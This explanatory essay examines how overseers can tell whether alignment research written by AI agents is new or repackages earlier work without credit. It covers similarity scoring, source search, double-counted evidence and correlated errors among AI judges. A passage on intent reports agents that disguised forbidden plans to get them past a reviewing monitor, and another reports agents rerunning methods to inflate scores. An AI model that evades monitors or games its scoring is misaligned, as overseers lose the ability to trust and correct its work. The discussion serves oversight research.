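# How to tell whether alignment research done by AI is new or existing work in disguise

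## What counts as disguised derivative research?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended and how to check that they do. Some of it deals with failures that researchers can already measure, such as sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) or deception. Other work deals with questions that have no agreed test, such as how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. People used to do all of this research, but AI agents now do some of it.

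An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes, runs and writes up alignment research with little human direction. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a team of nine AARs, each a copy of the company's model Claude with its own workspace. They shared findings on a forum, and a server returned a score for each idea. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the same experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues call this kind of task "outcome-gradable" because a single number shows how well a method worked. They add that most alignment research is not outcome-gradable.

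Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, ran a later version on ten alignment failures. Four "librarian" agents first write a survey of earlier methods. Five AARs then work in parallel on one failure. Each reads the survey and a leaderboard of past scores, searches the web, ranks a few candidate methods and writes up the top one as a short paper with at least five references. After a monitoring model approves the code, the AAR trains a small target model for about half an hour, and a separate program scores the result. Then the cycle repeats. The agents produced 1,601 methods this way, too many for a person to check by rerunning them.

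The overseer is the person or body that decides whether to accept and rely on an AI system's research output, such as a team lead, a company's review board or a government institute. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect that as automation advances, human researchers will come to resemble a funding body that evaluates what a grant has produced. The overseer sees a paper and some scores, but not how the idea developed. The research the overseer accepts may then feed into what Bowkis and colleagues call an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next AI system is not pursuing a hidden objective.

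Some of the papers an overseer receives will present an idea as new when someone else published it years ago. Disguised derivative work takes its central idea from an earlier work, the source paper, without crediting it, and is worded so that the link is hard to see, whether or not anyone intended this. To see past the wording, a reader has to recover the core mechanism, which is a description of the method's inputs, its steps and the signal it relies on, without its coined names. Idea-level plagiarism is the broader term for reusing a method or argument without credit, as opposed to reusing its wording.

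### New, credited and useful

Praise for a research result often conflates four properties that require different evidence. An idea is new to its author if the author had not met it before, so the evidence is what the author had read. It is new to the world if nobody had published it, so the evidence is the literature up to that date. The text and references show whether the write-up credits the work it draws on. The experiments show whether the method is useful, meaning that it does what the overseer needs.

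Suppose an automated alignment researcher (AAR) is asked to detect when a language model is making things up, and it submits a method called "resonance auditing". The method asks the model each question in thirty different phrasings and flags the answer as unreliable if the responses vary widely. Suppose also that an obscure workshop paper described exactly this procedure some years earlier under the name "paraphrase spread". Whether the AAR's paper is disguised derivative work depends on facts beyond the method itself.

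| What happened | New to the author | New to the world | Source credited | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AAR read the workshop paper during its literature search and left it out | No | No | No | Yes |
| The AAR never had access to the workshop paper | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The AAR cites the workshop paper and reports a test on newer models | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The AAR devises a different test that nobody has described, cites the nearest work, and the test fails on every model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

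Only the top row is disguised derivative work. The row below it is independent rediscovery, which means reaching an existing idea without having had access to it. The two papers could be identical word for word, so we can tell them apart only by a provenance record, a dated log of what a researcher, human or AI, read, tried and wrote on the way to a result.

Whether an idea is "new to the author" is hard to determine when the author is an AI agent, even with a complete log. The AARs of Chen and colleagues start every cycle in a fresh session and carry over only a file of notes, but the underlying model was trained on an enormous body of text before the project began, and that text may have included the workshop paper. The idea also doesn't always come from the agent. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a study of agents that do AI research end to end, found that people still play a pivotal part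 in building benchmarks, especially in forming ideas.

A result can be new and still fail to credit the work it builds on. In November 2026, a committee of five physicists reported on an AI proof of a long-sought result in mathematical physics, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). The theorem that OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak, so the committee wrote stricter tests, and the proof passed them. The result was new and correct, but the committee found that the earlier work on which the construction rests "is not properly credited".

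A method can also be more novel without being more useful. In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues let an AAR keep a method only if a language model judge rated it novel enough. Benchmark scores held up or improved. But in a separate audit of the trained models' behaviour, the more novel method did much better against power seeking and worse against sycophancy.

### The five-point similarity scale

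To say how close a piece of AI-written research comes to earlier work, one needs a measure. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, gave experts 50 research documents that AI systems had written and told them to hunt for the sources. The experts then scored each document for its similarity to existing papers:

- 5: the method corresponds one-to-one to the methods of one or two earlier papers.
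- 4: a significant part of the method is a mix of two or three earlier papers.
- 3 and 2: the resemblance is weaker, and weaker still at 2.
- 1: the document is original.

Gupta and Pruthi counted a score of 4 or 5 as plagiarism. On their stricter count, which required the source papers' authors to confirm the match, 24% of the documents scored that high. When a peer reviewer asked how the scale related to earlier ones, they replied that they knew of no authoritative rubric for measuring plagiarism in research. They likened a score of 4 to "mosaic plagiarism", a common name for stitching together pieces of several sources. So the count depends on a cutoff between 3 and 4 that is only a reasonable convention.

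The scale measures how closely a paper resembles earlier work, not whether it credits that work. A paper that cites a published method and improves one step can score 4 or even 5 with nothing wrong with it, since most fields advance by extending cited work. The documents that Gupta and Pruthi flagged were highly similar to earlier work and also failed to acknowledge it. The two may not occur together in AAR papers, so an overseer has to record similarity and acknowledgement separately. A reference list alone is weak evidence of proper credit, because an AAR can meet a quota of five references and still omit the paper that supplied the idea.

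Recombination scores 4 almost by definition. In work on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), Chen and colleagues' AARs combined two known kinds of technique: further safety training and a direct edit to the part of the model's internal activity that governs refusal. Such a combination can be a real finding, for instance when neither part works alone. An honest write-up credits the source of each part and presents only the combination as new.

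The scale is harder to apply when an idea comes from another field, because the score depends on what the scorer has read. Questionnaire designers have long repeated a question in different words to catch careless respondents. If "resonance auditing" came from that practice, a survey methodologist might give it a 5, while an alignment expert who had never designed a questionnaire might give it a 1. Such a paper can still contribute the finding that the old technique works on language models. It becomes disguised derivative work when it also presents the technique itself as new.

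Independent rediscovery, which has happened many times in the history of science, can also score 5. A peer reviewer of Gupta and Pruthi's paper thought it might be acceptable for a person to forget or re-invent existing work, but not to take an idea without crediting it. A legal essay, *Plagiarism, Copyright, and AI*, allows for this distinction by separating honesty about sources from scholarly quality, which includes knowing the relevant literature. A researcher who rediscovers a published method after a careless search has failed on quality, and also fails on honesty if they still don't cite the earlier paper once someone points it out.

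### Why the definition leaves out intent

Formal findings of research misconduct in the United States depend on the accused's state of mind. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* explains that investigators must determine whether the accused acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and that they have rarely made a finding on recklessness alone. Codes of conduct tend to describe the act instead. The Committee on Publication Ethics' definition of plagiarism, which the journal publisher JMIR reproduces, covers presenting other people's data, words or theories as one's own without proper acknowledgement. The Dutch code of research integrity, quoted in *How do PhD candidates perceive good research practices*, calls for accurate citation of other people's ideas and procedures as well as their text.

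An overseer has good reason to follow the codes here, because a language model can omit a source without any intent to deceive. In *The Provenance Problem*, Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025) imagine a scholar whose chatbot produces a paragraph that closely tracks an obscure 1975 paper by one Smith. The scholar has never heard of Smith, and the chatbot may be unable to trace the paragraph back to her. Smith's work could have influenced the paragraph in three ways. The scholar may have given the chatbot Smith's paper, or one citing it, and read it carelessly; the chatbot may have found it in a live search; or the influence may have come only from the model's training, where no one can trace it.

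People do something similar when they reproduce an idea they have met before and sincerely believe it is their own. Psychologists call this cryptomnesia. Earp and colleagues count two separate wrongs in such cases. One person receives credit they did not earn, and another loses credit they did earn. Disclosing the use of AI partly repairs the first wrong but does nothing for the person who lost credit.

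They also concede that a model might arrive at Smith's idea by chance, and would have done so even if she had never written about it. The definition of disguised derivative work excludes that case because it requires that the idea *comes from* the earlier work. But a finished paper seldom contains evidence of where its idea came from, so an overseer can usually establish from the text only that the idea matches an earlier one and that the credit is missing.

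The definition ignores intent, so it covers both an agent that deliberately disguises a source and one that merely fails to mention a paper. Deliberate disguise is possible. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs, and eight contained an attempt to get a forbidden plan past the reviewing model by describing it in misleading terms. Those agents were hiding rule violations rather than borrowed ideas, but an agent that can do this can also reword a source to hide where an idea came from.

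Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University and David Resnik of the US National Institutes of Health discussed who is responsible for such an omission in a commentary published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on May 18, 2026. As Northwestern University's *Policing plagiarism of ideas in generative AI-assisted research writing* (2026) reports, they distinguish copying text from plagiarism of ideas, which means using someone's underlying ideas without appropriate credit. The university's account calls this "essentially a form of intellectual theft". Copied text is a shrinking problem because AI tools rephrase so easily, but borrowed ideas are still a problem and are hard to detect. Hosseini and Resnik hold the person who uses the tool responsible, and they want official definitions of misconduct to state that a person can commit it while using one. Hosseini's reason is that someone who does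 no background research and does not review the output carefully may never learn that the tool has plagiarised.

"Theft" is an odd word for something a person can do without knowing it. Earp and colleagues hold that the scholar in their example has not plagiarised in the conventional sense, since nobody can credit a source they do not know exists. If a forgetful colleague had passed on Smith's idea, that colleague would bear some of the blame. A chatbot is not a moral agent and cannot be blamed, so they write that this share of the blame seems to evaporate. For oversight, the duty to check matters more than the blame, and Hosseini and Resnik have the stronger position on that duty. But they assume one person reviewing one manuscript. When AARs produce hundreds of papers, the duty passes to whoever runs them and whoever accepts their results, and careful reading alone will not be enough to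 fulfil it.

### Source search and comparison

Checking a paper for a hidden source takes two steps, which Gupta and Pruthi tested separately. The first, source search, is finding candidate source papers among the millions that exist. The second, comparison, is judging whether the core mechanisms of the new idea match those of a candidate paper.

Apart from the coined names, "resonance auditing" and the workshop paper describe the same method: put one question in many phrasings, collect the answers, measure their spread and treat a wide spread as a warning. Anyone reading the two papers side by side would see this in minutes, but the workshop paper is hard to find because a search for "resonance" will not turn up "paraphrase spread". Finding sources was also the bottleneck in the tests that Gupta and Pruthi ran on software. Comparison is not always quick either, and their experts often spent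 more than an hour reading a single document against candidate sources.

The search and comparison steps also fail in different ways. If the comparison is poor, a second reader can look at both papers and disagree. If the search misses the source, the overseer sees an empty result, which looks the same as originality. Two numbers therefore describe any detection method. Recall is the share of truly derivative items, or of true sources, that the method finds. The false-alarm rate is the share of original items that it wrongly flags as derivative. Both are needed because a method that flags nothing has a false-alarm rate of zero but also a recall of zero.

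## If an alignment method works, why does it matter whether it is new?

A training method that makes a model safer is worth having, whoever thought of it first. Checking a paper for a hidden source is also slow, so an overseer might reasonably ask why anyone should do it.

For much alignment research, it doesn't matter whether a method that works is new. Chen and colleagues set their AARs to work on ten failures that public benchmarks already measure. For each failure, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results hold wherever the ideas came from. The agents also cost about $4 an hour to run, while the team paid human researchers $150 an hour for competing ideas. If a few dollars of agent time turns up a forgotten method and shows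 that it still works on a current model, the overseer has spent the money well.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, makes a similar distinction. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he is most optimistic about automating the alignment research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, and he expects that research to help with the more conceptual kind. Openly derivative writing can also be useful. A member of the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, wrote *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* for colleagues, and says in it that very little of the content is novel. The note cites the work it distils and collects it in one place.

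The objection is weaker when "it works" is a judgement. Chen and colleagues point out that their benchmarks and audits are only proxies for how a deployed model behaves, and that they did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training. An overseer who relies on such a method has to infer from its scores how the model will behave in situations nobody has measured. That inference can go wrong if the overseer doesn't know which results share an origin or what other people have found about the method.

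### Counting one result twice

Suppose an overseer initially gives a 20% chance to the claim that checking a model's answers for consistency will catch most of the false statements it makes in real use. The overseer then reads two favourable reports, the old workshop paper on "paraphrase spread" and an AAR's paper on "resonance auditing". Each has a likelihood ratio of 4, so its result is four times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false.

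Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, so the first report brings the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. The effect of the second report depends on how much it adds to the first:

| Relation of the second report to the first | Likelihood ratio, given the first | Final odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | 4 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Borrowed idea, new experiment | 2, say | 2 to 1 | 67% |
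| The first result in disguise | 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

The middle row is probably the usual case for AARs, because they run their own experiments. A new experiment adds evidence, but it can't independently test an assumption that both reports share. Here the assumption is that a model changes its answer when it is making things up. Both methods would fail on a model that gives the same false answer to all thirty phrasings. Two teams arriving at the same method separately would also give the overseer some reason to think it sound, but the overseer loses that support if one team copied the other.

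Medical researchers make this mistake even when they can see the sources. *Overstating the evidence* (Senn, 2009) collects examples from leading journals. One team reviewing lung-disease drugs counted a trial twice, once on its own and once in a paper that pooled it with another trial. Another team, reviewing antibiotics for ear infections, apparently counted the same 197 patients twice, comparing them with groups of 178 and 189 patients and entering the results as two separate trials of 375 and 386 patients.

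The damage varies. *Duplicate publication of articles used in meta-analysis in Korea* found duplicates in 6.9% of the pooled analyses it examined. Its authors could recheck only two of these. In one, the duplicates raised the average effect from 2.01 to 2.14, and in the other they did not change it. *How publish-or-perish culture drives evidence fragmentation in oncology* cites a worse case, in which covert duplicates led reviewers to overestimate a treatment's benefit by 23%. All of these cases involve repeated data, so they are closer to the bottom row of the table than to the middle one.

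Duplicates can also distort a search for the best method. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their top score for each failure is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements. The most common form of cheating they found, in 26 of 39 confirmed cases, was rerunning the same method in the hope of a higher score. An agent that resubmitted an old method under a new name would get the same extra chance at a high score, but the entry would look like a new idea.

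### Many papers from one model

Two reports are easy to untangle, but Bowkis and colleagues worry about much larger bodies of evidence, and about systems more capable than the people assessing them. They describe a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps establish the safety of the next. Agent N and its human colleagues produce the overall safety assessment of Agent N+1. This assessment has to include a calibrated probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is good enough, the developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2.

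Producing that estimate involves what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A task is fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria for success, unlike a crisp task such as proving a theorem. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement about it is systematically flawed.

Two such tasks are central to their argument. One is measuring safety through proxies, such as honesty evaluations, and judging how far the results carry over. Researchers need proxies because nobody can safely release a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves. The other is combining evidence whose uncertainties are correlated. Physicists once believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, and they corrected the mistake after later experiments. Alignment researchers may not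 get the chance to correct theirs, because an overoptimistic assessment could lead to the release of a misaligned system before anyone finds the error.

Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when AI agents do the research. Training on human approval tends to leave the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. Agents also make mistakes that don't resemble human ones, and they write so much that reviewers hurry. Agents with the same weights, training data and training signal are also likely to go wrong in the same places. Their example is a set of ten papers by Agent N, each giving evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. The papers are reassuring if treated as independent, but if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and the theory is wrong, they all fail. Senn describes a similar mistake, in which researchers analysed rat pups as independent observations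 although pups from one litter share a mother.

Bowkis and colleagues write about undetected errors and correlated evidence, so applying their argument to disguised sources is an inference, though a short one. They note that some correlations are easy to identify, such as when two papers use the same interpretability technique (a way of examining a model's internal workings). Giving the technique a new name in the second paper would hide that correlation. But finding every hidden source would not make the evidence independent, since ten copies of a model can share an error without copying earlier work.

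The available measurements of such shared errors come from AI judges (models that grade other models' answers), not from research papers. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families and found an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten judges were worth 3.5 independent ones, and that three leading models from different companies were worth only 1.4. They could not identify the cause, so shared training data is a plausible but not established explanation.

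The correlation among AAR papers could be higher or lower than among judges. But overseers may well use AI judges to review those papers, and the figures apply more directly to that use. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that judges overrate weaker models, especially those from the same provider, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer. Asking three models whether an AAR's paper is sound may not be much better than asking one.

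A reader who replied to the online summary by Bowkis and colleagues argued that the main problem is weak evidence, not false confidence, because people know AI-written research is unreliable and will discount it. Millions of AI papers might then move opinion only as far as thousands of human ones would. Sensible people may well behave this way, and a large enough discount on the whole body of work would prevent overconfidence, but a discount on each paper would not. If an overseer cuts each paper's likelihood ratio from 4 to 2 but treats ten papers as independent, their confidence still rises from 20% to 99.6%. If all ten restate one result, it should rise only to 33%. A blanket discount severe enough to prevent this would also throw away the results that are independent, whereas an overseer who knows which papers share a source can discount those and keep the rest.

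### Known flaws that disappear with the name

People usually look up a method's weaknesses by searching for its name. Consistency training, for example, teaches a model to respond to a request the same way whether or not someone has added flattery or a jailbreak to it. Chen and colleagues cite a finding by Africa and Mani that this can reinforce misaligned tendencies the model already has. If an AAR submitted the same procedure as "echo tuning", a search for that name would not turn up the finding. A good sycophancy score wouldn't reveal the problem either, if the damage were to some other behaviour.

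Broader testing can catch some side effects. When Chen and colleagues used an AAR to train an early version of one of Anthropic's models, they scored all ten failures together and rejected any method that made one of them significantly worse. This catches only the side effects that somebody thought to measure, and the earlier literature may be the only warning of the others.

Warnings about flawed work can fail to reach later researchers even when the work keeps its name. Senn describes an analysis of passive smoking that included a study whose results were impossibly precise for its size. The statistician Peter Lee pointed this out in a journal. A later paper in the same journal used the analysis to illustrate a method for dealing with missing studies, without citing Lee. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* identified 847 publications that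 had pooled evidence from trials that were retracted, either before or after the publication appeared. Of these, 324 (38.3%) appeared after at least one of the trials they used had been retracted. Presumably some of the 324, but not all, were finished before the retraction.

Losing a name matters even if names give poor protection, because a careful reviewer can check a named trial for a retraction in a minute but can't check a source they don't know exists. The lost history may also be favourable. If other teams have already tested "echo tuning" under its old name, the overseer could use their results, which nobody picked as the best of 150.

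### What can AI researchers originate?

The papers an automated alignment researcher (AAR) writes are evidence of how capable it is, as well as evidence about alignment. A company that believes its AARs are producing new ideas has a reason to hand them more of the research, including the choice of what to study. If the ideas came from uncredited papers, the company is overestimating what its AARs can do.

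Anthropic had a mild form of this problem with its model Claude Mythos Preview. In the first weeks of internal use, several people claimed that the model had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or of a different kind. Some apparent discoveries were "reliable execution of a human-specified approach", so the ideas had come from a colleague's instructions rather than a published paper. Checking where the ideas came from changed Anthropic's estimate of what the model had contributed, and the result was one of four reasons it gave for concluding that AI had not doubled the company's rate of progress. Anthropic concedes that it followed up only positive claims.

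Decisions of this kind rest on evidence that could easily be misread. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that a staff survey cited in an earlier Anthropic risk report gave little evidence about the level of risk (METR, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research and development. Outsiders can't easily settle such questions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. A few impressive results that look new could change such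 a judgement, so it matters whether they are new.

To show that an agent can originate ideas, an idea has to be new to the agent, but not to the world. One outside partner gave Mythos Preview a machine learning task whose solution nobody had published, and the model rediscovered four of the solution's five key insights. That is better evidence of originality than a celebrated method the agent had read about. However, success at one kind of task may not carry over to another. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. If an agent carries out borrowed ideas well, that is a reason to give it more of that work, but not yet to let it decide which ideas to pursue.

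### When the source would change the decision

A method's origin matters when knowing it would change what the overseer decides. The overseer usually doesn't know the origin, but can apply this test by imagining that a search has found an earlier paper with the same core mechanism and asking what they would then do differently.

Whether the source affects the decision to rely on a method depends on how much confidence the overseer requires. In the earlier calculation, knowing the source lowered the estimate from 80% to 50%. That changes the decision if the overseer requires 70% confidence, but not if the requirement is 40%, which both estimates meet, or 90%, which neither meets. In those last two cases, searching for double counting would be wasted effort, although searching for known flaws might not be. Whom to credit always depends on the source, but the overseer can correct a reference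 list after approving a method.

A paper may therefore need a source search for one decision but not for another. A team that wants "resonance auditing" as an extra alarm can test it on its own model and switch it on. If the team offers the method as a second, separate reason to believe the model is honest, or as a sign that its AARs can invent monitoring techniques, it first needs to know about "paraphrase spread".

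## How often do AI systems present existing ideas as their own?

How hard an overseer should search for a hidden source depends partly on how often AI-written papers repeat someone else's idea. A long search is much easier to justify if one paper in four does this than if one in a thousand does. Estimates so far range from well under 1% to about half. They cover different kinds of research, and much of the range comes from differences in how people looked for earlier sources.

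### Thirteen experts and fifty documents

The expert study by Gupta and Pruthi is the closest to what an overseer would do by hand. They recruited 13 natural language processing researchers, mostly PhD students or recent graduates. Twelve of the researchers each named a topic they knew well, such as machine translation metrics or ways to reduce hallucination. Gupta and Pruthi then generated five research proposals per topic, using software that Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto released with a 2024 study of AI-written ideas. Each expert picked three of the five to investigate, for a total of 36 proposals.

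Of the other 14 documents, four were proposals that Si and his co-authors had published as exemplars, and ten were papers showcased by the developers of The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole machine learning papers.

The software that generated the fresh proposals already included steps to avoid duplicates. It retrieved related papers, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet (an Anthropic model from 2024) write 500 seed ideas per topic, dropped near-repeats, expanded the rest into full proposals and ran a tournament to pick the strongest. A final filter searched a database of papers and removed the roughly 1% of proposals that the model judged substantially similar to an existing paper. Gupta and Pruthi told a peer reviewer that the model also had explicit instructions not to copy or build upon the papers it retrieved.

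Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to assume that each proposal was probably a rephrased version of existing research and to "find the original paper to prove this point". Only papers published by April 2024 counted. Whenever an expert gave a proposal 4 or 5 on the five-point similarity scale, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the supposed source paper's authors and adjusted the score based on their reply.

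Source authors confirmed that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) reused existing work. Seven of these scored 5 and five scored 4. Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the source authors for six more, and counting those brings the total to 18 (36%). Sixteen documents scored 3 and fourteen scored 2. Only two seemed completely original to the experts.

The 14 examples chosen to show what the systems could do fared no better than the fresh proposals. Of the four exemplars from Si and his co-authors, one scored 5 and another scored 4. Of the ten papers by The AI Scientist, two scored 5 and one scored 4. Source authors confirmed all five cases, for a rate of 5 in 14 (36%), against 7 in 36 (19%) for the fresh proposals. The numbers are too small to make much of the difference, but choosing examples for apparent quality evidently didn't exclude borrowed ideas.

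### How new vocabulary hid an old method

The invented method "resonance auditing" has a real counterpart. One of the four exemplars, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", proposes a way to estimate how unsure a language model is of its answers. The expert traced it to *Generating with Confidence*, a 2023 paper by Zhen Lin, Shubhendu Trivedi and Jimeng Sun that addresses the same problem for "black-box" models, whose inner workings the user can't inspect. The proposal scored 5, and Lin, Trivedi and Sun agreed after reading it.

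The clearest renaming concerns the object at the centre of the method. Lin and his co-authors call it a weighted adjacency matrix, and the proposal calls it a "resonance graph". To see that these are the same thing, suppose a model answers one question three times and a program scores each pair of answers for similarity of meaning:

| | "1912" | "In 1912" | "1915" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1912" | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
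| "In 1912" | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| "1915" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

This table is a weighted adjacency matrix. Drawing a dot for each answer and joining each pair with a line, thick for 0.9 and thin for 0.1, gives a weighted graph that holds the same information. In either form, how tightly the answers cluster suggests how confident the model is. Calling the drawing a "resonance" graph introduces a metaphor without adding a step to the method.

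Gupta and Pruthi matched every component of the proposed method to a specific part of the source paper, with the descriptions reworded and the presentation rearranged. Someone who has only the proposal has no reason to search for "adjacency matrix". The proposal had passed the duplicate filter in the pipeline that produced it, and the expert reviewers in the 2024 study also missed the match, though nobody had asked them to look for sources.

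In a second confirmed case, the match is less exact. The AI Scientist wrote a paper called "DualDiff" about diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise step by step. DualDiff combines the outputs of two such models using learned weights. The expert traced this to a 2024 paper on a "Switch Diffusion Transformer", which has an identical weighting mechanism. DualDiff also has a "diversity loss", a term in the training objective, where the source paper has a "diffusion prior loss". Both losses use distances between pairs of outputs, but Gupta and Pruthi call them only closely analogous, and they find the idea of training at several resolutions in a third paper. A strict reader might score this 4 instead of 5, although the source paper's authors confirmed the 5. The AI Scientist ran 20 rounds of literature search while writing the paper but never cited the source.

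A model that coins a name for every method it describes will disguise existing methods by accident. Gupta and Pruthi's cases therefore don't establish that a model has learned to disguise existing work through careful rewording, which they suggest as a possibility.

### Is 24% too high or too low?

The 24% figure is probably too low. A single expert examined each of the 36 fresh proposals, often for more than an hour, but that is not long to search a literature. Gupta and Pruthi therefore treat the figure as a lower bound.

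The study's design also pushed the figure up. The experts knew the hypothesis, and their instructions asked them to focus on finding scores of 4 or above. They could choose three proposals out of five, which let them pick the ones that already looked familiar. One of the 13 experts was the study's first author. According to Gupta and Pruthi's replies to their reviewers, he had assessed ten of the showpieces during early exploratory work and given six of them a 4 or higher. Only five of all 14 showpieces ended up that high, so the source authors must have persuaded him to lower at least one of those scores.

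Source authors lowered a third of the experts' scores by one point and another 22% (four documents) by two points or more. Judging by the published counts, the experts appear to have first flagged 24 documents. Source authors replied about 18 of these, leaving 12 at a score of 4 or 5 and lowering six below 4, so about two thirds of the experts' suspicions held up. If the six unanswered claims held up at the same rate, the total would be 16 documents, or 32%. A reviewer worried that source authors are biased because a "yes" gives them credit, but they evidently didn't just say yes, since they lowered more than half of the scores.

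Even without any bias, 12 out of 50 is a small sample. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 37%.

Gupta and Pruthi defended their instructions by comparing the task to finding bugs in software. Someone who assumes the code has bugs will find more of them, and other people can then confirm each one. The comparison works well for the resonance graph but less well for a score of 4, because there is no test for whether a "significant portion" of a method came from elsewhere.

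A bigger problem is that no experts searched human-written proposals for copying in the same way. When a reviewer objected, Gupta and Pruthi had a language model search old peer reviews of 990 papers, submitted to four conferences in 2016 and 2017, for complaints of copying. The rates ranged from 0.8% to 6.3%, far below 24%. But Gupta and Pruthi themselves argue that ordinary reviewers miss borrowed ideas unless someone tells them to look. Human-written papers might show much higher rates of copying if experts searched them as they did the AI-written proposals. So although the 24% is evidence that AI-written research often matches earlier work closely, it is poor evidence that AI does this more than people do.

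The format of the proposals may also partly explain the missing credit. Gupta and Pruthi asked models for proposals with citations in a separate, preliminary experiment. The models mostly cited a few well-known papers, so a reference list would probably not have supplied the missing credit in many of the flagged proposals.

### Measurements on newer models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 model, and much stronger ones now do this kind of work, so the 24% is best read as a historical rate. More recent studies cover newer models and far more ideas, but they measure different things.

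Gupta and Pruthi made an early attempt to measure how widely AI ideas range. They converted the titles of about 100 human papers and 100 AI proposals on each topic into embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar texts close together. The AI titles were 0.76 times as spread out as the human ones. When they added abstracts, the ratio was 0.81 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.72 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some gap is to be expected, since the human papers came from many different authors and the AI proposals came from one piece of software.

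Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*. For each of 11,683 published papers, they collected four to eight earlier works that probably inspired it, showed the titles and abstracts of those works to nine recent models and asked each model for a new idea. Another language model then sorted the human and AI ideas by the gap they addressed and the kind of method they used. Only 12.1% of the human ideas set out to connect separate lines of work, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% of the AI ideas, depending on the model. Merging existing approaches was the main method in 5.1% of the human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the AI ideas.

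More reasoning did not help. When Chen, Zhao and Cohan let the small model Qwen3-8B think at length before answering, the share of its ideas that aimed to connect things rose from 49.7% to 71.1%. Two models from different companies, given the same earlier papers, also produced ideas that were more similar to each other than to the human idea.

None of this shows that the ideas were old. But an uncredited mix of known methods scores 4 on Gupta and Pruthi's scale, so a model that often combines methods has more chances to get that score. Most of the combinations had some substance. The sorting model flagged 20.6% of Qwen3-8B's ideas as superficial stitching, but at most 1.2% of those from each of the seven models outside the Qwen family.

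Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, come closer to measuring repetition, and they searched human papers in the same way. They froze the literature of a research area at the end of 2025, had AI agents write proposals from it and compared these with the papers that people published in 2026. In one supplementary test they asked how often an earlier paper had already stated the same thing. The test covered one area, research automation, and one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It used 1,136 human papers and the same number of proposals from each of four versions of the agent:

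| Part of the idea that an earlier paper already stated | Human papers | AI proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | 19.1% | 8.4% to 12.7% |
| Motivation | 37.1% | 12.9% to 31.0% |
| Approach | 3.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Research plan | 3.0% | 0% to 0.1% |

Of these rows, "approach" is the closest to a core mechanism. It covers about 39 human papers and three to six AI proposals per version. If these figures are taken at face value, the AI repeated earlier methods far less often than people did.

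The search method makes the result weaker than it looks. Software picked the five nearest earlier papers for each document, using titles and abstracts, and a language model decided whether they matched. Such a search is likely to miss a source that uses different words. Every document that Gupta and Pruthi's experts scored 5 had already passed a broadly similar automated check. The human papers are easier to match, because researchers who continue their own group's work tend to keep its vocabulary. Zhong and colleagues note that such continuations raise the human figure, and warn that the low overlap does not make the proposals more original. The test also doesn't account for credit, so it counts a properly cited extension as a repeat.

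Another result from the same project shows that ideas can match even when copying was impossible. Two of the six models had training data that ended before 2026, and the agents could search only papers from 2025 or earlier, so these two models could not have seen the 2026 papers. They still matched those papers more often than the newer models did, with an average idea-matching score of 3.1% against 1.7%. The 2026 papers scored between 10.5% and 13.9% when compared with one another. People and models that start from the same literature will sometimes arrive at the same next step. Some of the matches in Gupta and Pruthi's study could have arisen this way, although their source papers were old enough for the model to have trained on them.

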